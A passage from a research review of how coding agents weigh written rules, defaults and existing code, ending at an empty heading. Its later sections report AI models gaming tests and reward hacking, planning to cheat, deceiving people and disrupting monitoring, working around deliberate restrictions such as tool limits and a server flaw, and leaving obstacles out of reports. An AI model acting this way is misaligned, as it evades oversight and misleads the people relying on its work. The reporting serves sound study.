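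Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 API changes from popular Python libraries, all released after December 2023, and tested eleven models trained before then. The changes covered 45 functions that the libraries had removed or advised against, 128 functions with a new name, parameters or return type, and 97 entirely new functions. For each change, the researchers asked the models for a short working program that used the current version. Every prompt included a short notice of the change, and the fuller condition added the official documentation.

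A model judge first decided whether the code showed any attempt to follow the update. Its decisions matched human labels on 91.4 percent of 1,000 examples. The researchers then used the correct version of the library to run the programs that had passed this test. With only the notice, 74.6 percent of the programs showed an attempt to follow the update, and 42.6 percent of those ran successfully. With the documentation, the figures rose to 92.9 and 66.4 percent.

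A program can crash without having reverted to the old API, so the breakdown of the failures is more informative. It covers the most helpful version of the prompt, which included the documentation and instructions to reason step by step and check the result. Eleven models each wrote a program for each of 270 changes, and 195 of the 2,970 programs did not follow the update. By the paper's percentages, about 32 of these used only the old API, 24 mixed old and new, and 82 left out what the update required. Most of the others used something irrelevant or invented.

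Clear reversions therefore made up about 2 percent of all the programs (56 of 2,970). The true figure is probably higher, because some of the omissions were reversions too. In one, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for the new function `numpy.unique_values` but called the older `numpy.unique`. If every omission were a reversion, the rate would be just under 5 percent. The programs that attempted the update but crashed may include more reversions. Wrong parameters caused 27 percent of those crashes, but Ashik and colleagues don't report how often these were the old version's parameters.

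These models were old by design, and most were small. Newer ones can do very well on a similar test. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a Google test with 117 requests for code that calls Gemini models. A response failed if it used one of the old SDKs, the libraries that Google had since replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2 percent of the time with no guidance and, according to Google's summary, 96.6 percent of the time with a skill that described the current SDK and linked to the documentation. By the formula in the previous section, the skill prevented about 95 percent of the failures.

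Two earlier models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, passed only 6.8 percent of the time without the skill but also did very well with it. The older 2.5 series improved much less. The low starting scores are partly due to gaps in training data, since a model may never have seen the new SDK. Google wrote both the skill and the test. Even so, the old SDK was a very strong default, and current guidance nearly eliminated that default in the best model.

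### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Models can also revert to a familiar answer when someone changes a well-known problem. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, studied this in reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One problem changed Fibonacci's rabbits, a classic puzzle about how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and gave the usual growing sequence. Another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

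The full test has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. A wrong answer could mean that the model misread the new condition, so a judge model read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought and decided whether the model had taken the condition in. For attempt k, let pₖ be 1 if it had and 0 if it had not, and let cₖ be 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is then

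p-pass@1 = sum of cₖ × pₖ ÷ sum of pₖ,

which is the share of correct answers among the attempts that began with the right understanding.

Some models can run with or without the long chain of thought. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B fell from 74.3 percent without it to 38.3 percent with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80.0 to 65.9 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed (70.1 and 69.4 percent). More reasoning therefore made some models worse at following an unusual condition, even after they had understood it. Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happened. The model considered so many interpretations that it lost track of the plain one, assumed the user had made a mistake, or paid attention to only part of the instructions.

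Telling the model to trust the problem helped only partly. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the best of three such hints raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 29.6 to 42.7 percent, compared with 72.8 percent on the original problems. Cutting the chain of thought short raised accuracy on the altered problems to 51.5 percent but reduced it to 28.7 percent on the originals.

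Other models released up to May 2025 had the same weakness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the standard solution.

Newer models still do this, though not all of them. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9 percent on the originals and 50.7 percent on the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions, with 80.5 percent compared with 50.5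 percent on the originals.

The researchers also tested which of the original riddles each model had memorised by giving it the first 40 percent of each one and asking it to continue word for word.

| Model | Original riddles correct (%) | Altered riddles correct (%) | Originals recited almost exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
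| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |

Better recall of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on the original and lower accuracy on the altered version. In 90.8 percent of the errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a trick that was no longer there. But memorisation doesn't make reversion inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86 percent of the altered ones correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and generally weaker model, did worse than Opus on the originals but better on the altered versions.

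Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used extended thinking, so their results don't show whether the problem Jang and colleagues found with long reasoning has improved since 2025. These failure rates also don't carry over directly to project rules. In most of the altered problems, nobody tells the model that the change is deliberate, whereas a line in a context file is plainly an instruction. The Tower of Hanoi case is the closest to a project rule because its prompt explicitly ruled out the familiar problem.

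### What makes a habit hard to override

How common a habit is doesn't predict very well whether it will survive a contrary instruction. Python programmers use f-strings constantly, yet Tang's agent avoided them in every run. A habit seems harder to override when it is part of how the model solves the whole task. Replacing an f-string changes only one expression, whereas moving to CSS Modules means adding a file and reorganising the component. A memorised riddle is the extreme case, since the model has learned the entire solution along with the question.

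The API experiment also suggests that a model can fall back on an old call when the function's name is familiar. Functions that still existed in a changed form made up less than half of the 270 changes but accounted for about 170 of the 195 programs that did not follow the update. Only three of the 195 involved a function that the library had removed or advised against. Some of the roughly 170 cases may be harmless, though, because a program can leave out a new optional parameter and still be correct.

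Rules are also easier to follow when they supply a replacement, but just naming the replacement may not be enough. For functions that a library had removed or advised against, the short notice named the alternative, and models used it 59 percent of the time. Adding documentation on how to call it raised that to 95 percent. GPT-4o mini needed the documentation less than most models, rising from 89 to 100 percent, while the older CodeLlama-13B rose from 16 to 89 percent.

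Each of the seven Python bans that never failed came with an alternative, such as `print` for `logging`. The CSS rule that failed in 17 of 21 runs also came with one, so naming an alternative doesn't guarantee compliance. Tang suspects that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but did not test the same rule in both forms. In Harness-IF, agents broke requirements slightly more often than prohibitions, which does not support this idea.

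A replacement may also cover only the main use of the forbidden tool. A raw socket can fetch a web page but can't split a URL into its parts, so the agent went back to `urllib` for that. Models use NumPy in many tasks that don't require it, so a team that bans NumPy and names another library for matrix calculations may still find NumPy in code that generates random numbers. A clearer rule would state whether the ban covers such minor uses and what to use instead. The direct evidence for this comes from only nine runs, all with one rule and one model.

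If habits are easiest to override when the replacement is a small local change, a plain written rule should override most of the defaults that Zhu and colleagues found in their web application, such as returning an ID as a number.

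## Defaults, existing code and written rules: which one the agent follows

Zhu and colleagues tested such a rule after measuring how far existing code could move agents away from their defaults. Their study covers 5,625 runs with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI.

The web application in the main experiments tracks projects and their tasks. It has six endpoints, pieces of code that each answer one kind of request. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. Each endpoint has its own file. The agents had to add a seventh, which returns a single task.

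The researchers chose six details that this job leaves open. The endpoint can return an ID as a number or as text, and a field name can be `project_id` or `projectId`. It can return the record as is or inside an outer field called `data`. The remaining details are the name of a true-or-false field, how the code reports an error, and whether the code looks up a label in a dictionary or uses a chain of `if` statements. Hidden tests accepted both options for every detail. With the six existing endpoints removed, the four agents shared a default for each detail and chose it in 359 of 360 runs.

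### How existing code displaces a default

Zhu and colleagues then restored the endpoints and rewrote them so all six used the opposite of the default. The agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they had used a dictionary for the labels in 59 of 60 runs when there were no endpoints to copy, but never did so when every endpoint used a chain of `if` statements.

The prompt contributed to this result because at this stage it told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, although it didn't mention the detail under test. The experiment therefore shows that agents can work out a convention from code and apply it when asked, which is a weaker finding than if they had copied the code unprompted.

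Most projects are less uniform, so the researchers also varied how many files used the less common option. The table gives the results for text IDs and for all six details pooled. The pooled column counts the non-default option for every detail except the labels, where it counts the dictionary.

| Existing files that use the option | New endpoint returns a text ID | New endpoint uses the option, all six details |
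|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 | 0 of 360 |
| One task file | 13 of 59 | 74 of 359 (21%) |
| Two task files | 49 of 60 | 175 of 360 (49%) |
| Three task files | 60 of 60 | 347 of 360 (96%) |
| Three project files, no task files | 0 of 60 | 13 of 360 (4%) |

Three task files determined which type of ID the agents used, while three project files had no effect. In all 45 Sonnet runs where at least one project file used text IDs, those files appeared in the agent's context, and in 22 of the runs the agent discussed the mismatch. It still copied the task files. The task files dealt with the same kind of record as the new endpoint, but they were also in a different part of the repository from the project files, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

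The effect of a single example also depended on which file it was in. When one file used text IDs, Sonnet returned text IDs in 1 of 15 runs if that file created tasks, 3 of 15 if it updated them, and 10 of 15 if it listed them. GPT-6 Sol needed two examples, but moving those two between files changed its result from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15. For the spelling of field names, Sonnet followed one example in the listing file in 11 of 15 runs, but followed two examples in the other files in none. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus in the one case tested.

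The listing endpoint may have had more influence because, like the new endpoint, it reads tasks without changing them. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the result means that a team halfway through changing a convention cannot rely on agents to continue the change, even after converting most of the files.

### What remains of the default

In mixed code, the agents followed a pattern about as often when it was not their default as when it was. When only one task file used a dictionary, which is their default, they used one in 27 of 60 runs. When only one task file sent errors to a central handler, which is not their default, they also did so in 27 of 60 runs. When two task files used the pattern, the counts were 43 for the dictionary and 42 for the central handler. This comparison covers only two details, so a default might still have a small effect as a tiebreaker.

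The results were different for the `data` wrapper. When all three task files used it and the project files did not, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used it in every run, but Sonnet used it in only 8 of 15 and Opus in 9 of 15. Both Claude models used it in every run when the project files also used it. In the runs where they omitted it, they may have been following the project files or falling back on a habit of returning the plain record.

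The researchers also rewrote the endpoints in four public Python, Go and TypeScript projects in the same way and gave no guidance about the choice. The agents matched the error handling in the nearest code in all 945 runs that passed the tests and had a classifiable result. They were less consistent about the wrapper. When the nearest endpoints used it, GPT-6 Sol copied it in 94 of 105 runs and Sonnet in 54 of 105. In the Go project, Sonnet returned a plain record in all 30 runs, including 15 in which both the nearest endpoints and those for a similar resource used the wrapper. Habit plausibly explains those 15, because none of the rewritten code followed the default.

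Existing code can therefore override one default but not another in the same model. Its effect also varies between projects. In the TypeScript project, Sonnet copied the wrapper in all 30 runs.

### A written rule against unanimous code

In the final stage, Zhu and colleagues asked for text IDs or the `data` wrapper when all six existing endpoints used the default. The request therefore conflicted with both the agent's habit and the existing code. Some prompts contained a written rule, and others contained a code snippet, such as `"id": str(task.id)`. A run succeeded if the new endpoint passed the tests and used the requested option.

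| Requested option and model | No guidance | Rule | Snippet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text IDs, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Text IDs, GPT-6 Sol | 0 of 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrapper, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Wrapper, GPT-6 Sol | 0 of 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 0 of 60 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

The written rule reversed the outcome almost completely, but it also included a sentence giving it priority over existing code. When the rule was to use text IDs in the new endpoint, that sentence was "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers." (Handlers are the functions that answer requests.) Zhu and colleagues did not test the rule without such a sentence, so this experiment can't show whether the agents needed it.

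A snippet was enough for GPT-6 Sol, but Sonnet ignored the text-ID snippet every time, even though it had been the agent most likely to copy a single file with text IDs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example is just one more precedent alongside the existing code, whereas a rule specifies which precedent to follow. Teams that want to change a convention should therefore write a rule as well as give an example.

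The researchers also moved the rule from the task description to the context file, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The rule worked in 60 of 60 runs in both locations, compared with none of 60 runs without a rule. These results do not rule out a difference of up to about six percentage points between the two locations.

In the four public projects, adding a context-file rule that required the wrapper raised the success rate from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. The rule worked in all 15 of Sonnet's runs in the Go project, where 30 runs guided only by existing code had produced no wrappers. All three failures came from Sonnet in one Python project. In two of them Sonnet kept the plain record, and in the third it used the wrapper but failed a test.

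### When the written rule is out of date

A rule that can override every example in a project will do so even when the rule is wrong. Xu and Wu describe a case at Supabase, a database company. After its dashboard moved to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces, one of the company's skill files for agents listed the version as 18 for 13 days. Xu and Wu also cite a check of 356 public repositories, which found that 23.0 percent had context files referring to code that no longer existed.

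A test of the consequences used 40 small Python projects, built so that the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Each project came with a feature request that required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, with GPT-6 Sol, each attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, making 320 runs.

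With only the outdated file, 90.1 percent of the choices (649 of 720) followed the file and 4.2 percent followed the code. The rest matched neither. Each convention appeared in both directions, so a general preference for one option can't explain this. The rules were ordinary lines, such as the one requiring print, with no wording that gave them priority over the code. Claude Code adds its own preamble about overriding defaults, but Codex doesn't, and Codex followed the file more often (93.9 percent, compared with 86.4). Apparently a rule can override the code without such wording, at least in a context file.

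Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to represent money and how to handle configuration, but both agents mostly followed it on the other 14 kinds of convention. Xu and Wu did not investigate why. Agents might be more cautious about money than about style because a mismatch in how two parts of a program represent money can produce wrong amounts.

Following an outdated instruction file can damage code that already works. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing modules to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, they failed in 17 of those runs. In one case, Codex had replaced a named set of values called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. Claude Code left the existing code alone.

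The second condition added one sentence to the user's personal context file, which applies to all their projects. The sentence was an instruction to follow the code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency in the final message. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Codex stopped rewriting modules, and every run passed its tests.

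The sentence is a good remedy only if the file, rather than the code, is out of date. If maintainers have just adopted a new convention and haven't yet converted the code, an agent following the sentence would keep using the old one. Xu and Wu suggest distinguishing true rules, such as running the tests before saving a change, from descriptions of the code that are phrased as commands. An agent can check a description against the code, but it can't tell from the code alone whether the maintainers intend to change it.

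### Following a standard that requires worse code

Agents might follow written rules mainly because the rules usually describe good practice. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by including some standards that required bad practice. Each project had a STYLE.md file with ten engineering rules, and the project's existing code contradicted either four or all ten.

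In one version, the standard required the better option and the existing code used the worse one. For example, the standard required money to be stored as whole numbers of cents, while the code used floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. In the other version, the standard required floating-point money and timestamps without a time zone, while the existing code used neither. The agents followed the standard on every contested choice in all 39 trials, which included three models in one harness and a second agent in another. Good programming judgment can't explain this result, because the agents wrote the worse code when the standard required it.

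The researchers then compared a correct standard, an outdated one and no standard, with ten trials of twelve tasks for each. The agent chose the better option in 100 percent of decisions with the correct standard and in none with the outdated one. With no standard and only good code to copy, it did so in 33 percent. An outdated standard was therefore worse than none, and Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting outdated standards files if nobody corrects them.

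The 33 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Zhu's study, in which agents almost always followed unanimous code. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues told their agents to follow existing conventions and asked for an endpoint very similar to existing ones. The tasks in the other study each needed different logic, so the existing code may have looked less relevant. It is unclear how many of the better choices came from the code, since the comparison had no condition that removed both the standard and the examples.

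### When two instructions conflict

A project's rules may conflict with the system prompt, the user's request or a tool description, as well as with existing code. In the E0 pilot, Huang and colleagues placed opposing style rules on two instruction surfaces and recorded which one the agent followed. They used four pairs of rules and nine models, most of them older than those in the main Harness-IF test. They tested each pair again with the rules swapped between surfaces, so that the content of a rule would not decide the result. Ordinary programs did all the scoring, and 889 of the 916 runs had a clear winner.

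The researchers ranked the five surfaces for each model, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. System prompts, project files and user messages tied at 2.22, ahead of tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions at 4.56.

They also estimated the strength of each surface with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn head-to-head results into a ranking. If surface i has strength βᵢ and surface j has strength βⱼ, then

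P(i wins against j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

The estimates were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user messages, 0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. By this formula, an agent would follow a rule in a project file in about 87 percent of conflicts with a skill description, 76 percent of those with a tool description and 52 percent of those with a system prompt.

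The order found in the pilot is a general tendency. When Huang and colleagues analysed the nine models separately, only six reproduced it exactly. Agents can still follow most of the rules on a low-ranked surface when no other instruction contradicts them. In the main test, they followed 78.6 percent of the rules in skill descriptions and 73.6 percent of those in system prompts, although the two sets of rules were different.

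In *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), all eight models favoured both the system prompt and the user's request over the project's documentation when they conflicted. The comparison used 32 test cases, each with one deliberate contradiction between two of these three sources. Depending on the model, system prompts won between 61.1 and 94.4 percent of their conflicts with the documentation, and user requests won between 66.7 and 95.7 percent. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, four models favoured the system prompt and four favoured the user.

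The two studies disagree about whether agents give a context file the same weight as the user's request or less. E0 swapped its rules between surfaces but used only four pairs of rules. OctoBench has a wider range of conflicts but few of each type, and a language model decided which side the agent had followed. Its cases covered safety as well as style. It is safer for a team to assume that a user's direct request may override the context file.

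### How much the instruction hierarchy explains

According to Xu and Wu, outdated context files override the code because the instruction hierarchy ranks them above tool output, which is how the code reaches the agent. This would explain why Claude Code could point out a conflict and still follow the file. If the explanation is right, a new instruction in favour of the code should reverse the choice, and it did.

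But that experiment varied only the content of the instructions, not their roles. Agents would produce the same results if they followed whichever explicit statement addressed the conflict, regardless of its role. A direct test would deliver the same outdated rule once in a user message and once as tool output.

The experiment with STYLE.md comes closer to this. The tasks told agents to reread the file, so it probably reached them as tool output, just as the code did, yet they followed the file over the code every time. This result is consistent with the hierarchy, because a user who tells an agent to read a standard may be giving that standard authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the written form or the order of reading explains the result.

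Zhu's snippet results are harder to explain by rank. The snippets were in the task description, which outranks tool output, yet Sonnet followed the existing code over the text-ID snippet in all 15 runs. It followed a written rule in the task description in all 15. The difference must come from the content. A snippet shows one way to write the code without requiring the agent to use it.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these influences in 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the test's 1,080 short scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario contains up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways to capitalise a field name. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its role and the label that introduced it.

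The order of conflicting instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 63 percent when they were in separate messages. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later instructions, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed the policy only 6 to 17 percent of the time, and its Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42 percent. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it 63 and 76 percent of the time. OpenAI trained those models to prioritize instructions by role, which is a plausible reason for the difference, although the model families differ in other ways too.

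In tasks that required a tool call or a new file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text appeared in a user message, labelled as the operator's policy. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The models' prompt formats also put tool definitions in the system message, and this extra text near the policy may have made the models less likely to follow it.

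These results weaken any explanation based on role alone. E0 placed tool descriptions near the bottom, but if role decided the outcome, they should do well in formats where they share the highest-ranking message. A role label also doesn't reliably identify who wrote an instruction. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labeled "user".

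The order of the files may have helped Xu and Wu's remedy work. Both Claude Code and Codex put the user's personal file before the project file in the same message, and Laddha and colleagues found that when lines in a message conflict, models usually follow the first. Swapping the two files would show whether the order mattered. Laddha and colleagues' finding may not apply here, because they tested no closed models and used mostly one-line instructions in artificial conversations.

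The instruction hierarchy is therefore a reasonable partial explanation, particularly for models strongly trained to follow it, but there is more direct evidence that explicit wording matters. Across the coding experiments, agents nearly always obeyed a clear statement about which option to use. Without one, they often copied nearby code, and when there was no code to copy, they used their defaults.

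### Why agents still break so many other rules

These near-total reversals seem to contradict Harness-IF, where agents followed only about 72 percent of the rules that went against their defaults. The tasks differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

One possible explanation is the number of rules. Zhu's agents had one contested choice and Xu and Wu's had four or five, while a Harness-IF task contained 25 to 35 rules spread over several surfaces. But the number of contested choices can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that worked from STYLE.md followed all ten of its rules through a series of tasks, even when the code contradicted every one.

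The kind of rule probably matters as well. An endpoint that returns a task has to return its ID in some form, so the agent must choose a form even if it forgets the rule. Many rules in Harness-IF require an extra action, such as writing a summary, and an agent can finish the job without considering it. Most failures there were omissions, and in some of them the agent may have lost track of the rule. Zhu's design leaves few opportunities for that mistake.

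The rules that agents followed also named the option to use, and switching to it meant changing only a few characters or adding a small wrapper. The rule about CSS Modules in Tang's experiment named its option too, but it required another file and a different component structure, and agents broke it in 17 of 21 runs.

Existing code can make a conflict easier to notice. An agent that has just read six endpoints with numeric IDs and a rule requiring text IDs has both options in its context, and Claude Code mentioned the disagreement in almost every run with an outdated file. If a rule opposes only the agent's default, the project may contain nothing that contradicts the rule, and the agent may revert to its default without any sign that it had a choice.

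Most of these tasks were also short. Zhu's agents added one endpoint and Xu and Wu's added one feature, each in a fresh session, so little other text could build up after the rule. Harness-IF used several user requests in a row. It also used a language model to judge most of the results, and errors in those judgments may have lowered the measured compliance.

No study has changed these conditions one at a time with the same rule, so their relative importance is unknown. The text-ID rule would be a good candidate for such a study because its result on its own is already known (29 of 30). Researchers could place it among thirty other rules, or late in a long session, and count how often the agent goes back to numbers.

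## Rules of conduct that oppose behaviour rewarded in training

The hidden tests in Zhu's experiment accepted an ID as either text or a number, so an agent could follow the rule to return text without failing them. Following other rules can make an agent fail its task. Suppose the maintainers of the warehouse project write "Do not edit the tests" in AGENTS.md, and one test contains a mistake that no correct program can pass. An agent told to get every test passing can appear to succeed by editing that test, but it will fail if it obeys the rule and writes a correct program.

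Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit of breaking such a rule. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model in training sometimes finds a way to score highly without solving the task as intended, and the reward reinforces that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

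What separates this kind of habit from a stylistic one is whether breaking the rule helps the agent reach a result that training rewarded.

### Why breaking a rule can pay

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. In a simplified version, let R be the reward, F the penalty and d the chance of detection. Let s₁ be the chance of completing the task by breaking the rule, and s₀ the chance of completing it while obeying. Breaking the rule earns more on average when

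(s₁ − s₀) × R > d × F.

Suppose completing the task earns a reward of 1, being caught cheating carries a penalty of 2, and the agent completes the task 90 percent of the time by cheating but only 20 percent of the time honestly. Cheating then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 35 percent. When the rule concerns a choice between print and logging, the agent is usually just as likely to complete the task either way, so breaking the rule earns no extra reward.

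Baum argues that training of this kind favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may also learn to obey only during safety training. This argument is theoretical, but an Anthropic experiment offers some support. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models that had learned to reward hack also began to deceive people and disrupt monitoring. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

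Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research compared versions of one model, o3, from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Rogero reports that later versions followed the grader's preferences more. This is fairly direct evidence that training can strengthen a model's tendency to do what its grader wants. But this training run included no safety training, and the researchers tested whose preferences the model followed, not whether it obeyed a written rule against cheating.

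### Telling an agent not to cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes short programming problems and larger tasks from real software projects, and changes their tests to contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

The researchers compared four prompts on the short problems. All four banned changes to the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop and explain the fault if it found a faulty test, and not to tailor the code to pass. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The table shows how much the strictest prompt reduced cheating on the short problems, and how much two later changes reduced it on the larger tasks. The last column is the share of cheating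 that each change prevented.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | 99% |
| Strict prompt, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% | Over 61% |
| Strict prompt, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 18% |
| Strict prompt, larger tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | 9% |
| Strict prompt plus a way to quit, larger tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | 83% |
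| Strict prompt plus a way to quit, larger tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% | 76% |

Much of the large drop on the short problems may have come from the strict prompt making the rule clearer, rather than from GPT-5 becoming more obedient. The loose prompts forbade only changing the tests, so an agent could write code to fit a faulty test without breaking the rule. The loosest prompt even called for such code, while the strict prompt ruled it out.

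On the larger tasks, the strict prompt helped much less. The contradiction may be harder to spot among many files, although Zhong and colleagues didn't test this explanation. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on tasks whose tests contradicted each other, they changed the tests more than 79 percent of the time, even though their instructions explicitly forbade it.

The harness also made the instruction to stop harder to follow. It required agents to complete a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission, so an agent that stopped to explain a faulty test would face the same failure again. Adding a way to quit, a short message asking for human help that ended the run at once, greatly reduced cheating by the two OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Because this changed the harness as well as the prompt, the reduction can't be attributed to wording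 alone.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found almost no effect from simpler instructions. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3 had to speed up a script for training language models. METR added one of four instructions to the task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the wordings and rates.

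| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| "Please do not cheat." | 16 of 20 |
| "Please do not reward hack." | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the script | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, a difference of two or three could be chance, and a small benefit could go unnoticed. A large benefit is unlikely, because if an instruction had halved the rate to 40 percent, the chance of seeing 14 or more plans to cheat in 20 runs would be less than 1 percent.

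The same model, o3, responded much better to the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench than to METR's "Please do not cheat", at least on short problems. Unlike METR's instruction, the strict prompt described the situation the agent would face and gave it something else to do. The tasks also differed. METR's had an honest solution that would have scored lower, and METR studied one task on which o3 was already very likely to cheat. Across a much broader set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs.

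Newer models still cheat, and seeing another agent cheat can make them more likely to do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated.

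Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most still copied one labelled as rejected. The label is a weaker signal than a rule because it doesn't forbid anything. But the result is worrying for a shared project, where one agent's workaround can become a precedent for the next. In Zhu's experiments, agents followed a written rule despite six contrary examples, but they had nothing to gain by copying the examples.

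### When a restriction blocks the task

An agent can also break a rule by continuing a task when it should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving real websites and systems. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact.

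The incidents that Anthropic described in detail happened during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026). In most cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

Coding agents often run into failed commands and missing packages, and an agent that stopped at the first error would accomplish little. Training that rewards finished tasks will therefore tend to reward trying another route. But a deliberate restriction and an accidental fault can look much alike to the agent, since both may appear as error messages.

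These incidents don't show how often Claude obeys such restrictions, because Anthropic didn't compare them with the times Claude met a similar restriction and stopped. Some of the restrictions were technical barriers, not written rules. Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But it notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines instructions with further training and automated checks.

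OpenAI had more success using instructions to reduce a related problem. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), instructions added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

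This rule may be easier to follow because reporting a missing file doesn't require the agent to abandon a task it could otherwise complete. Training could still have rewarded silence if a grader preferred replies that looked complete. The instructions were also part of the harness, written by the company that trained the model, so the result doesn't show that a line in a project's own context file would work as well.

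### Cheating rates without a known rule

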